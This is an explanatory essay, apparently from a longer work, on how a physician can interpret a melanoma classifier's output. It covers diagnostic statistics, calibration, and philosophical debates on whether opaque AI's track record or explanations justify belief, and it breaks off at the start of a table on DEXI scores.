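# Explaining a Cancer Classifier to a Physician: What the Explanation Should Convey and How It Shapes Belief

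## How melanoma is diagnosed and what a classifier reports

A cancer classifier is a computer program that estimates whether a medical image shows cancer. In dermatology, the image is usually a magnified photograph of a mole or other mark on the skin, and a physician reads the program's output before deciding what to do for the patient. Some programs also give reasons, such as the lesion's asymmetry, irregular border or large size. Ideally, the output and reasons correct the physician's judgment when it is wrong without changing it when it is right. Whether they do depends on what she ends up believing and on what grounds. She can like or trust the program and still have poor grounds for believing its output.

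Suppose a physician is examining a pigmented lesion that is asymmetric and wider than 6 mm. She can biopsy it (cut it out and send it to a laboratory), monitor it (photograph it and compare it with a new photograph some months later), or reassure the patient that it is harmless. The classifier reports "probably melanoma" and lists asymmetry and size as the reasons.

### Telling a melanoma from a mole

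Melanoma is a cancer of the melanocytes, the skin cells that produce pigment. A nevus, or mole, is a benign growth of the same kind of cell, which is why the two can look so alike. Melanoma makes up only about 1% of skin cancers but causes over 80% of skin cancer deaths (Caraviello, Nazzaro and colleagues, 2025, *Melanoma Skin Cancer*). At first it usually grows sideways through the outermost layer of skin, and surgery alone cures most patients at that stage. Later it grows downward and can spread to other organs. Early detection is therefore very important, but early melanomas are also the most likely to look harmless. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as a balance between missing an early melanoma and cutting out too many benign nevi.

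The main instrument is the dermatoscope, a magnifier with a light that suppresses reflection from the skin's surface. It lets the physician see colours and structures that the naked eye misses, such as the network of pigment lines, dots, streaks and blue-grey patches. Interpreting them takes practice. In a meta-analysis of 100 studies that Pham and colleagues cite, experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy recognised 85.7% of melanomas and correctly ruled out melanoma in 81.3% of other lesions, while primary care physicians using it recognised 49.5% and correctly ruled out 91.3%. In a reader study with 283 participants, which the medical news service HealthDay covered in *Dermatoscopy, Close-Up Imaging Provide Complementary Diagnostic Insight* (2026), readers identified more of the malignant lesions from dermoscopic images than from ordinary close-ups (85.0% against 74.2%) but fewer of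 the harmless ones (66.8% against 71.9%).

Physicians monitor lesions because some melanomas show no typical signs on the first visit. In one series, 59.2% of the melanomas found by monitoring had none of the conventional signs, and physicians detected them only by comparing old and new images side by side. Monitoring suits doubtful lesions, but Pham and colleagues advise against delay when a lesion already looks suspicious enough to biopsy.

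Histopathology, the examination of the removed tissue under a microscope, is the reference standard for diagnosing melanoma. Researchers count a physician's or classifier's answer as correct when it agrees with the pathologist's diagnosis, but pathologists often disagree with one another. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) had eight expert pathologists independently diagnose the same 792 suspicious lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. For melanomas that had not yet grown below the outermost layer of the skin, the eight were unanimous on only 10 of 73. The panel also disagreed with the hospital's own pathologist on 14.9% of the lesions.

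### The ABCD criteria, and what a finding is worth

The reasons on the physician's screen come from the ABCD criteria, a mnemonic for spotting melanoma with the naked eye: asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variegation, and diameter larger than 6 mm. Dermatologists, mainly in the United States, popularised it in the mid-1980s. Before that, as *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma* recounts, diagnosis relied on gross signs such as ulceration and bleeding, which appear late. A 2004 review, *Early diagnosis of cutaneous melanoma*, proposed adding E for evolving. *The ABCD rule of dermatoscopy*, by Nachbar, Stolz and colleagues, sets out a separate rule for dermoscopic images. The two are easily confused because the D in the dermoscopic rule stands for differential structure, and diameter is not one of its criteria.

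*Melanoma Detection in Pigmented Lesions ≤ 6 mm Selected for Excision* (De Giorgi, Cecchi and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,240 lesions that surgeons in Florence removed on suspicion of melanoma. Pathologists confirmed 609 melanomas, of which 434 were wider than 6 mm. **Sensitivity** is the share of diseased cases that a finding or test picks up, so a width over 6 mm had a sensitivity of 71% for melanoma. Of the 1,631 lesions that were not melanoma, 1,156 measured 6 mm or less. This gives a **specificity**, the share of disease-free cases that a test correctly does not flag, of 71% as well.

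Those two numbers give a third. Width over 6 mm turned up in 71% of the melanomas and in 29% of the rest, so it was about 2.4 times as common among melanomas. This is the **likelihood ratio**, how many times more probable a finding is in patients with the disease than in patients without it:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.713 ÷ 0.291 ≈ 2.4

A ratio of 1 would mean that the finding carries no information at all.

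How likely melanoma is after the finding depends on how likely it was before. Of all the lesions in Florence, 27% were melanoma. This is the **pretest probability**, the probability of disease before one takes a given test or model's output into account. Among the lesions wider than 6 mm, 48% were melanoma. A **credence**, by contrast, is how strongly a particular person believes something, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A physician who thinks melanoma is as likely as drawing the one marked card out of five has a credence of 0.2. If her patient is like those in Florence, and she knows only what the surgeons there knew before anyone measured the lesion, her credence is somewhat too low, since the pretest probability was 0.27.

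Caraviello and colleagues give sensitivities and specificities for all five letters, from which the likelihood ratios follow.

| Criterion | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 57% | 72% | 2.0 |
| Border irregularity | 57% | 71% | 2.0 |
| Colour variegation | 65% | 59% | 1.6 |
| Diameter over 6 mm | 90% | 63% | 2.4 |
| Evolving | 84% | 90% | 8.4 |

Diameter has the highest sensitivity of the five criteria in the table, at 90%. But it excludes melanomas of 6 mm or less, which made up 175 of the 609 in Florence, or 29%. Nearly a third of those 175 were already invasive. Sensitivity was therefore only 71% in Florence, probably because dermoscopy leads physicians to remove small lesions that they would once have left alone. The cutoff is also crude. De Giorgi and colleagues call it an analytic convention with no biological meaning. In their data, the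 odds of melanoma rose by 28% with each additional millimetre, so "wider than 6 mm" ignores the difference between a lesion of 7 mm and one of 15 mm. Lowering the cutoff is not an easy fix, because most small suspicious lesions are benign. At 4 mm or less, the surgeons removed nearly 14 lesions for every melanoma they found. The 2004 review also found no support in the data for a lower cutoff.

Asymmetry has a different problem, in that its diagnostic value depends on how it is assessed and in which lesions. Under the dermoscopic rule, the reader divides the lesion along two axes and compares contour, colour and structure on either side. *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images* reports that the physicians who devised the rule found asymmetry on both axes in 96% of melanomas and 24% of benign lesions, a likelihood ratio of 4. *Melanocytic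 lesions ≤ 6mm*, which describes a Brazilian series of 481 lesions, reports a sensitivity of 46.3% and a specificity of 56.1% for asymmetry, a ratio of about 1. One likely reason is selection, since dermoscopy had raised the suspicion of melanoma in 90% of those lesions. A sign that helps distinguish suspicious lesions from ordinary moles may add little once the ordinary moles have been excluded. The same caution applies to the Florence figures, because they don't include moles that were not removed.

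### From image to score

Older diagnostic programs measured the ABCD features with procedures that engineers wrote to trace the border and compute asymmetry or colour variation. A statistical rule then combined the results. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* (Sonune, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) explains that hairs, uneven lighting and badly traced outlines easily caused errors in these programs. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their own features from examples.

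Training starts with a large set of images, each with a label such as "melanoma" or "nevus". One widely used public collection, the 2019 release of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, has 25,331 training images (İsmail Mendi, Kose and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*). The network does arithmetic in successive layers, using a great many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in an image as pixel values. The early layers condense these into features, and the last layers turn the features into one number for each diagnosis. A training procedure compares these numbers with the label, works out which way to move each weight to bring the output closer to the label, and shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this over the collection many times. Researchers then fix the weights and test the network on images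 that they kept out of training.

The pathologists' disagreements show that some labels will be wrong, and training pushes the network toward those mistakes. The training procedure also doesn't specify asymmetry or diameter as features to use. The network may learn to respond to them, or to something that tends to accompany them, so its developers need another method to explain a result in those terms. A cropped photograph with no scale doesn't show how many millimetres wide the lesion is.

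### What the physician may see

The network gives melanoma a score, which is converted to a label, "melanoma" or "benign", by comparing it with a threshold that somebody chose. A developer can reach almost any sensitivity by setting the threshold low enough, but the classifier then also flags more lesions that are not melanomas. In PROVE-AI, a prospective study that Pham and colleagues discuss, researchers set the threshold in advance to catch about 95% of melanomas. On 603 lesions, 95 of them melanomas, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 37.4%. It flagged 92 of the melanomas and about 318 other lesions, so fewer than one in four of the lesions it flagged was a melanoma. In a test of ten consumer apps, covered in HealthDay's *Mobile Apps Rarely Meet Thresholds for Identifying Skin Lesions* (2026), two apps flagged every melanoma, with specificities of 13.9% and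 14.5%.

A score keeps information that a label discards, but it is not necessarily a probability. Dermoscopy Explainable Intelligence, or DEXI, rates lesions from 0 to 10, and researchers at the Mayo Clinic compared its ratings with biopsy results. HealthDay's *AI Tool Trained on Dermoscopy Images Helps ID Skin Cancer* (2026) reports that melanomas averaged 6.0, other skin cancers 7.8 and benign lesions 2.5. A 6 on this scale does not mean a 60% chance of melanoma. Even a score that looks like a percentage can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, so that about 20% of the lesions given a score of 20% are melanoma.

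DEXI also gives reasons, naming features such as asymmetry, border and colour that contributed to the score. Other tools highlight a region of the image, show similar past cases or write out a justification in sentences. All of these reasons concern the individual lesion, and a physician also needs to know how the tool has performed in the past to interpret its score. Jenny Link, the dermatologist who led the Mayo study, said in HealthDay's *AI Tool Helps Doctors Spot Skin Cancer* (2026) that before the study "I wouldn't know exactly what to do with the number". Afterwards she had a possible cutoff of 3.0, with a sensitivity of 93.7% and a specificity of 75% for skin cancer in general.

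Even that record provides little evidence for a physician worried about melanoma. The study included 79 cancers, 14 of them melanomas, and the sensitivity implies that the tool missed five cancers. Any number of those five could have been melanomas, so the tool may have caught anywhere from nine to all 14. DEXI also does not use the patient's age or history of melanoma, so the physician has to consider these herself.

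### How good the classifiers are now

In June 2026, *JAMA Dermatology* published *Limits of artificial intelligence models for skin cancer diagnosis in realistic settings*, by Julien Anriot of Claude Bernard University in Lyon and colleagues. The study, as described in The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, was a harder test for the software than most. Its 1,117 cases deliberately included rare and difficult lesions and images of uneven quality. Each case included the patient's demographics, the lesion's history, an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic one. Between March 2023 and August 2025, 652 physicians worked through test sets of these cases, assigning each lesion to one of nine diagnostic categories.

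The physicians averaged 65.9% correct. Those with under a year of dermoscopy experience got 59.1%, and those with more than ten years got 74.2%. An older neural network got 56.7%. The best model got 72.2%, roughly level with physicians of three to ten years' experience, according to HMP Global (2026), and significantly below the experts. It was a version of PanDerm, which *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2024) introduced. PanDerm is a foundation model, meaning that its developers first trained it on a large set of varied images, more than two million, and then adapted it to particular tasks. The best model received only dermoscopic images. A second version, which also received the ordinary photographs and the patient data, got 66.3%.

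The physician examining the asymmetric lesion must decide whether to biopsy it, which depends mostly on whether it is malignant rather than on which of nine diseases it is. The ranking changed on that question. The dermoscopy-only PanDerm had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82, against 0.65 for the physicians, and a specificity of 94%, against their 65%. The experts kept the highest sensitivity. If the model's two figures come from the same threshold, its sensitivity was only about 70%, so it missed about three in ten malignant lesions. At that sensitivity, a "malignant" result is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio near 12, but a "benign" result is a much weaker reason to send the patient home.

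These cases came from a test platform, and classifiers and dermatologists perform more similarly on patients in clinics. HealthDay's *AI Achieves Comparable Melanoma Diagnostics to Dermatologists* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 11 prospective studies in which classifiers had a sensitivity of 80.9% and a specificity of 75.6% for melanoma, compared with 78.6% and 75.2% for dermatologists. Most of the studies had a high risk of bias, largely because the classifiers were tested only on lesions that physicians had already picked out as looking like melanoma.

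## Whether a good track record is enough to justify belief

The physician examining the asymmetric lesion may know that her classifier does about as well as a dermatologist. Before designing an explanation for her, we have to decide whether she needs one or whether evidence of the model's past performance is enough. Holm (2023) names two answers. On the Validation View, clinicians may use an opaque model once it has passed established tests of safety and reliability. On the Explanation View, which Holm defends, they must have access to an explanation of why the model produced its output.

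A model is opaque, in the sense used here, when no human can follow how it gets from the image to the score. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine someone stopping such a program halfway. Nobody could describe its current state or work out the previous or next one. Publishing the code or teaching physicians to program would not change this, because the computation is too long and complex for anyone to keep in mind.

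### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London defends relying on track record by comparing classifiers with drugs, a well-known argument that Funer (2022) sets out in *The Deception of Certainty* in order to oppose it. Doctors long prescribed aspirin with only a rudimentary idea of how it works, and they still understand little more than that about lithium. Other treatments came with a causal theory that later turned out to be wrong. London concludes that carefully collected results are a better guide than the theories meant to explain them. He adds that clinicians' reasoning is often inaccessible to other people too, and that decisions that are "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". He would therefore put more effort into checking a model's accuracy and less into making it interpretable. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in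 *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, likewise argue for validation in place of explanations of individual outputs.

The comparison works fairly well when the classifier's output leads to a biopsy. The physician acts on a result she can't explain, as she would with lithium, and within days or weeks a pathologist tells her whether the lesion was a melanoma. It works less well when the output is "benign" and she sends the patient home. Nobody then examines the tissue, so she may learn of a mistake only if the lesion changes and the patient comes back.

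Drugs also differ from classifiers in how well their results carry over from one place to another. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, even though patients differ, whereas a classifier's performance can also depend on the camera, the lighting and how a nurse frames the lesion. London remarks, in a passage that Funer quotes, that a small change in a seemingly unrelated part of the data can greatly alter how much weight a model gives to each feature. This gives him good reason to distrust lists of influential features, but it is also a reason to doubt that a record from one clinic will hold in the next. *The Allure of Simplicity* argues that opacity may do harm in medicine in two ways, by keeping people from ensuring that a model generalises and by making clinicians and machines worse at deciding together. London's argument therefore supports relying on a record from conditions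 like the physician's own, but not on a high advertised accuracy alone.

### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the view in philosophy that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Jongsma apply a version of it to medical AI under the name **computational reliabilism**, which Durán had developed earlier with Nico Formanek for computer simulations. Their example is an imaginary system called dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right, on this view, because dose-AI is a reliable system and reliable systems give trustworthy results most of the time. The formal statement is a comparison of two probabilities:

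P(next results trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy, given that an unreliable process got the first results right by luck)

A program that flips a coin will classify all ten of ten lesions correctly about once in a thousand attempts. Anyone who sees only those ten answers may be impressed, but the eleventh will still be a coin flip. The inequality separates a real record from such a lucky streak, but it does not set how reliable a classifier must be to justify sending a patient home. Someone has to decide that separately, because a classifier can be far better than luck and still not be good enough.

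Since nobody can inspect the process, physicians need other signs that it is reliable. Durán and Jongsma adopt four from the earlier work. The first is verification and validation, which compares the system's answers with known solutions and experimental data. For a melanoma classifier, this mostly means comparing its output with pathologists' diagnoses of lesions it did not train on. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether a result is an artefact of the model. Researchers could brighten the photograph or crop it differently and see whether the score changes. The third is the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and the fourth is expert knowledge, meaning specialists' judgement of the system and its results.

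Durán and Jongsma care most about the fourth, partly because a system's reliability varies between institutions. They cite Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments and whose reliability differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A dermatologist who knows her own patients and equipment is better placed than the developer to notice such a difference.

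They also argue that an explanation can't justify belief in the way people want it to. Suppose a second program, the explainer, relates the size, shape and colour of a mole to the classifier's output. The physician reads that the classifier called the lesion a melanoma because it is asymmetric and wide. She now needs a reason to think that asymmetry and width really drove the output. The explainer may have left out variables that mattered, and it may be as opaque as the classifier. A third program that explained the explainer would raise the same question.

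The regress is real, but Durán and Jongsma's own standard can stop it. They allow a physician to believe a classifier whose workings nobody can survey if researchers have tested it. By the same standard, she may believe an explainer that researchers have tested. The regress argument therefore counts only against untested explanations. Durán and Jongsma partly accept this, since they end by adding transparency to their list of reliability indicators. There they call transparency necessary but not sufficient, although they say at the outset that more of it is not always necessary. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi find the two statements confusing together and think that the claim that transparency is unnecessary fits better with reliabilism.

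### From the average lesion to this one

Whether a track record justifies a belief depends on what the belief is. The algorithm in the PROVE-AI study classified 282 of 603 lesions correctly, or 47%, so its record doesn't justify believing that it is usually right. But its threshold worked as intended, since only three of the roughly 193 lesions it didn't flag were melanomas.

Given the classifier's record, a physician who sees a flagged lesion isn't justified in believing "this is melanoma," or even in taking the words "probably melanoma" literally. She can justifiably believe that about 22% of the lesions it flags are melanomas. If it doesn't flag a lesion, she can justifiably believe that the chance of melanoma is about 1.6%, as long as her patients resemble those in the study. The phrase "most of the time" in the definition of reliabilism has to be judged separately for each kind of output,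 because this classifier's flags are much less reliable than its negative results.

Even the 22% is an average over flagged lesions, some of which must have looked alarming to anyone, while others must have looked like ordinary moles. The physician is looking at a single patient's lesion, and she can see that it is asymmetric and wider than 6 mm. She would most like to know how often flagged lesions like this one, on patients of the same age, turn out to be melanoma.

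Even without an explanation, better validation can help justify a physician's belief in a classifier's result. Researchers can report results separately for large and small lesions, or for older and younger patients, but they soon have too few cases in each group. PROVE-AI had 95 melanomas, so dividing them into ten equal groups would leave fewer than ten in each. Funer describes an "epistemic gap" between these statistics and the individual patient, who may be an outlier. The physician narrows the gap by using background knowledge to judge which general findings apply to her patient.

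To combine the classifier's score well with her own observations, the physician needs to know what the score already includes. She should raise her credence because of the lesion's width only if the classifier hasn't already taken width into account. For some facts, she can find this out from the manual. DEXI, for example, never receives the patient's age, so she knows to consider age herself without any explanation of the individual score. Asymmetry is harder, because a network that receives the whole image may or may not respond to it. Unlike an overall accuracy figure, a faithful explanation can show her whether the network responded to asymmetry in this lesion. This seems to be the best reason for wanting an explanation even from a model with an excellent record.

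*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) claims more generally that when a decision-maker in a high-stakes setting can't explain why a model prompts one decision and not another, that can raise reasonable doubt about whether the decision is justified. The seriousness of the doubt depends on its source. If the physician only wonders how often the model errs, she can look at its track record. But if she has noticed that the photograph is blurred or that the lesion is of a rare type, the model's average accuracy is no longer enough, and she has a specific reason to want more.

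### Why a justified belief may fall short of knowledge

A man looks at a clock that shows three o'clock. It is three, but the clock stopped twelve hours ago. He had a decent reason for his belief, but it is true by luck, and most people would deny that he knew the time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* starts from the idea that a belief that is true by accident is not knowledge. The **safety condition** rules out such luck by requiring that a person's belief could not easily have been false. The man's belief fails this condition because he would still have believed it was three if he had looked ten minutes later.

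Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, think that doctors who rely on opaque AI are in a similar position. In their example, an opaque system predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return, and her doctor believes the prediction. They argue that even if the prediction is correct and the doctor has good evidence that the system is reliable, his belief still isn't knowledge, because he is lucky that it is true. The stakes are high, AI systems sometimes malfunction, and he can't see how this one reached its answer or check whether the answer is correct.

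Their argument uses a version of the safety condition that they call **Safety\***, which requires that the doctor's belief could not easily be false relative to his own perspective. Suppose that the system is working perfectly and would not have gone wrong in any similar case. On an ordinary reading of safety, the doctor's belief may then be safe, whether or not he can tell. But it could still easily be false relative to his perspective, because nothing available to him distinguishes this occasion from one on which the system has malfunctioned. If Safety\* is necessary for knowledge, he lacks knowledge whether the system is working or has malfunctioned.

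In the melanoma case, a physician who believes a positive result from an algorithm like PROVE-AI's doesn't know that the lesion is a melanoma, since more than three in four such results are wrong. If the result is negative, her belief that the lesion is harmless is very likely to be true, since only about one unflagged lesion in 64 was a melanoma. But a high probability of being right doesn't by itself amount to knowledge. Someone who holds one ticket in a 64-ticket lottery is also very likely to lose, and many philosophers deny that she knows before the draw that she will lose.

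To recommend a biopsy, the dermatologist needs only a justified belief that the chance of melanoma is high enough to warrant a small operation, not knowledge that the lesion is a melanoma. A 22% chance would be enough for most patients and physicians. The pathologist's report then gives her a much better basis for the next decision. The doctor in the breast cancer example has no such test, since he must advise on treatment now and the cancer may not return for years. Schmidt and colleagues' worry therefore applies more strongly when a dermatologist reassures a patient than when she recommends a biopsy, because reassurance isn't followed by a pathologist's report.

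Their argument may also rule out too much. Physicians depend on MRI scanners whose inner workings they can't fully explain, as Durán and Jongsma point out in a discussion of responsibility, and on laboratory values that they can't check at the bedside. Scanners and laboratories malfunction too, and the stakes can be just as high. Either doctors rarely gain knowledge from instruments, or opaque AI is different. The difference may be that engineers understand how a scanner usually fails and can watch for it, while a neural network may fail on an image that looks ordinary to everyone. If so, the physician lacks a warning when the classifier is failing, and a list of reasons may not give her one.

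The reasons on her screen would make her belief safer only if they tended to look different when the output was wrong. "Asymmetry and size" does poorly on this test. According to Caraviello and colleagues, 28% of lesions other than melanoma are asymmetric and 37% are wider than 6 mm. A classifier could give the same two reasons for wrongly flagging a large, asymmetric mole as for correctly flagging a melanoma. Schmidt and colleagues may be right that opacity deprives the physician of knowledge, but it doesn't follow that this explanation restores it.

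### What the physician can do with reasons

Funer replies to London by appealing to what a physician owes her patient. The physician is an **epistemic authority**, someone whom others believe on a subject because she knows more about it than they do. Her thinking may be hidden from the patient, as London rightly says, but the patient can ask for her grounds, judge whether they are coherent, and decide on that basis whether to trust her. Nobody can question an opaque output in this way. Funer argues that if the physician adopts an output she can't interpret or fit with the rest of what she knows, she loses her authority on that question and can't take responsibility for the recommendation.

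This claim is too strong for the decision to biopsy. If the patient asks why the mole has to come out, the physician can answer that a program that catches about 97% of melanomas flagged it, and that roughly one in five of the lesions it flags is a melanoma. The patient can weigh that reason against a scar, and the physician can defend it to a colleague. Human reasons are also not always as open to inspection as Funer's contrast suggests. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the assumption that people can effectively inspect human decisions. Durán and Jongsma note that we usually accept explanations that people give after the fact.

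Funer would accept opaque models for decisions that are medical in a narrow sense and need little moral justification, provided the models meet quality standards and are checked for bias. The more a decision affects a patient's life, the more he wants the physician to be able to trace how the model reached its recommendation. His examples of far-reaching decisions include long, burdensome treatments and the continuation of life support. Removing a suspicious mole seems much closer to a narrowly medical decision, although a melanoma on the face, or a patient who has already had twenty biopsies, would make the decision harder.

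Durán and Jongsma reach a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. They hold that justified belief in a reliable output is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some physicians give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others, also to be safe, wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the output but disagree about what to do. Neither an explanation of how the algorithm arrived at the risk nor a better accuracy figure would settle their disagreement. Similarly, a physician with a perfect explanation of a 22% chance of melanoma would still have to decide how many harmless moles are worth removing to catch one cancer.

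In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026) make a more modest case for reasons, which I think is sounder because of its concessions.

They accept that researchers can establish a model's reliability, and even its fairness, without knowing how it works. They argue that knowing a model's reasons can improve the physician's own judgement, not that transparency is necessary for the justified use of AI. In their example, a doctor favours one treatment and the model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into it, finds that the patient's ethnic group has a genetic disposition to a disease she had overlooked, and changes her mind. If she had found that the association was spurious, she could have kept her original plan. If the model had been opaque, she could only have deferred to its recommendation or refused it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations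 in medical AI* (2025) lists this inability to resolve disagreements rationally among the problems that opacity causes.

A stated reason can also suggest a causal hypothesis. Lim and colleagues mention a model for predicting outcomes after cardiac arrest, in which the outcome was associated with the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for deciding which patients should receive a particular form of resuscitation. The association alone didn't show why creatinine mattered, and Lim and colleagues say that question needs further work.

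For the physician with the pigmented lesion, the benefit depends on whether the reason is new to her. She had already seen the asymmetry before she turned on the classifier. If the explanation instead pointed to a small blue-grey patch near the edge, she might look again with the dermatoscope, and she would learn something whether or not she ended up agreeing. Lim and colleagues restrict the argument to explanations that closely approximate how the model works, and they leave open whether any exist for the models most worth using.

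### Trust in the classifier and trust in the physician who uses it

People often say that explanations build trust, and Ferrario and Loi try to work out what this could mean. They define trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, so a physician trusts a classifier to the extent that she is willing to use its outputs without checking them. An explanation fosters trust, in the sense they care about, only if it helps to justify the belief that the classifier is trustworthy and that belief causes her to monitor it less.

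Since belief and monitoring can vary separately, there are four combinations.

| | She checks the outputs | She rarely checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Her belief that the classifier is reliable is justified** | She has read the validation studies and still examines each lesion herself | She has read the studies and accepts most outputs as they come |
| **Her belief is unjustified** | She has only seen the advertising, but examines each lesion herself | She has only seen the advertising and accepts most outputs as they come |

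The four physicians might give similar answers to a survey about how much they liked the tool. Only the physician at the top right has the kind of trust that Ferrario and Loi want, and only if she stopped checking because of her justified belief.

Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations do not contribute to the physician's own trust in the classifier. This fits their definition of trust, because a physician who compares the reasons for every output with the lesion is monitoring the classifier, and someone who trusted it fully would have no use for the reasons. The physician's justification for trusting the classifier has to come from evidence that it is reliable, and Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations provide such evidence.

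One suggested source of evidence is the physician's own experience of comparing the classifier's diagnoses with those she would have made without it. This check is weaker than it looks, because she and the classifier can make the same mistake. Some melanomas show none of the conventional signs at first, and both could easily judge such a lesion harmless. Their agreement would then increase her confidence in the classifier even though it was wrong. She needs to compare its diagnoses with pathology reports and with what happens to the patients later.

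Patients are in a different position because they rely on the physician and the classifier together. Ferrario and Loi call this pair the **AI-user dyad** and argue that explanations may well help to justify trust in it. If the physician doesn't trust the classifier completely and uses the explanations to catch some of its mistakes, the pair is more reliable than the classifier alone, and her patients have better grounds for relying on the pair without checking.

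This would have to be tested for any real pair, and Ferrario and Loi only sketch how it might hold. The explanations must lead the physician to reject more wrong outputs than she otherwise would, without rejecting many more right ones. If "asymmetry and size" leads her to accept a false alarm or drop a correct doubt, the pair does worse than it would with no explanation. Her patients would then have less reason to trust the pair, even if both they and the physician felt more confident.

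### Discharge with no physician in the loop

Some patients in England no longer get a pair.

At the 2026 congress of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology, Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London presented results from two hospital sites where software discharges some patients with suspected skin cancer by itself. The system first checks that the image is dermoscopic and good enough to use, then classifies the lesion, giving priority to the more dangerous diagnoses (HealthDay, 2026). If the result is benign, the software discharges the patient without any clinician reviewing the case. High-risk cases go to a dermatologist who assesses the images remotely.

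The two sites managed 8,391 patients in this way, and 86% consented to autonomous decisions. The software selected 37% of cases for discharge at one site and 32% at the other, and after exclusions it discharged 31% and 25%. If those shares apply to all 8,391 patients, the software alone discharged between about 2,100 and 2,600 people. Teledermatologists discharged roughly another quarter at each site. Between 26% and 29% of patients had a biopsy, compared with 43% in conventional face-to-face care. The team estimates that the pathway saved clinicians 2,851 hours.

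For the discharged lesions, there is no physician with a belief to justify, and no one to read an explanation. The pathway's designers do believe that very few of the lesions the software calls benign are cancers, but this belief is about the average case. This is the Validation View in practice, with the justification depending entirely on the software's track record. Ferrario and Loi's argument from the pair doesn't apply, so patients have to rely on the software and on whoever monitors its results.

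The record so far is encouraging but short. The researchers found few false negatives and no adverse outcomes within the available follow-up, but HealthDay doesn't say how long that was. Even with complete follow-up, seeing no adverse outcomes in 2,100 people would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 700, by the usual 95% limit. The follow-up also has to be long enough for a missed melanoma to be detected. An early melanoma may take some time to cause any harm that a hospital would record, and a benign result gives the patient a reason not to come back. The most useful evidence would come from tracing the discharged patients in cancer registries over several years.

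## Turning a stated probability into a belief about the patient

If a classifier reports "80% melanoma", the physician shouldn't yet take 80% as her own probability that the lesion is melanoma. Even in the developer's data, lesions scored at 80% may not have been melanoma 80% of the time. Melanoma may also be much rarer in her clinic than in that data. If half of the developer's lesions were melanomas but only one in twenty of hers is, an 80% that was accurate for the developer's data should give her a probability of about 17%.

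### Calibration

A classifier is **calibrated** if its stated probabilities match outcomes. Of the lesions that it scores at 80%, for example, 80% are melanoma. In general, for every score p:

P(melanoma, given a score of p) = p

Calibration is different from accuracy. A program that gave every lesion in the Florence series a 27% chance of melanoma would be perfectly calibrated there, since 27% of them were melanomas, but it would be useless for deciding which ones to remove. A classifier can also rank nearly every melanoma above nearly every mole while its percentages are far too high. A physician can't detect this error from sensitivity and specificity, because they depend only on which side of a cutoff each lesion falls.

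Researchers check calibration with a **reliability diagram**. They take lesions with known diagnoses that the network did not train on and group them by score, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. For each group, they plot the average score on the horizontal axis and the share that were melanoma on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the classifier overstates the risk. The check needs many lesions because, even if a classifier is perfectly calibrated, 100 lesions scored at 80% could easily include anywhere from 72 to 88 melanomas by chance.

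Neural networks are often overconfident, partly because training keeps pushing their scores toward 0 and 1 even after they classify the training images correctly. **Temperature scaling** is a simple correction. A network computes one raw number for each diagnosis, and a formula turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Developers divide all the raw numbers by a constant, the temperature T, before applying the formula. They choose the T that gives the known diagnoses in a separate set of lesions the highest probability overall.

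The effect is easiest to see in odds, which are the probability of melanoma divided by the probability of anything else. A probability of 80% is odds of 4. With only two possible diagnoses, temperature scaling does this:

corrected odds = (original odds)^(1/T)

If T is 2, odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1, so 80% falls to 67%, and 99% falls to 91%. A score of 50% does not change. The lesions keep their order, so the classifier is no better at telling melanomas from moles than before.

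A score can be far from the observed frequency, as it is with DEXI, the tool from the Mayo Clinic study. Mevorach, Farcomeni and colleagues explain in *A Comparison of Skin Lesions’ Diagnoses* (2025) that DEXI's score is ten times the combined probability of melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The last two are the most common skin cancers and kill far less often than melanoma. If DEXI were calibrated, about 30% of the lesions scoring 3 would be one of these three cancers.

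Serra-García, Ferrera and colleagues (2026), in *External Validation and Characterization of a Convolutional Neural Network*, tested DEXI in Barcelona on 3,301 lesions from patients at high risk of melanoma. One member of the team works for Canfield Scientific, which makes DEXI. The team reports sensitivity and specificity at three cutoffs, so readers can estimate how many lesions scored between them and construct a coarse reliability diagram as a table.

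| DEXI score | Chance of cancer if calibrated | Cancers | Benign lesions | Share that were cancer |
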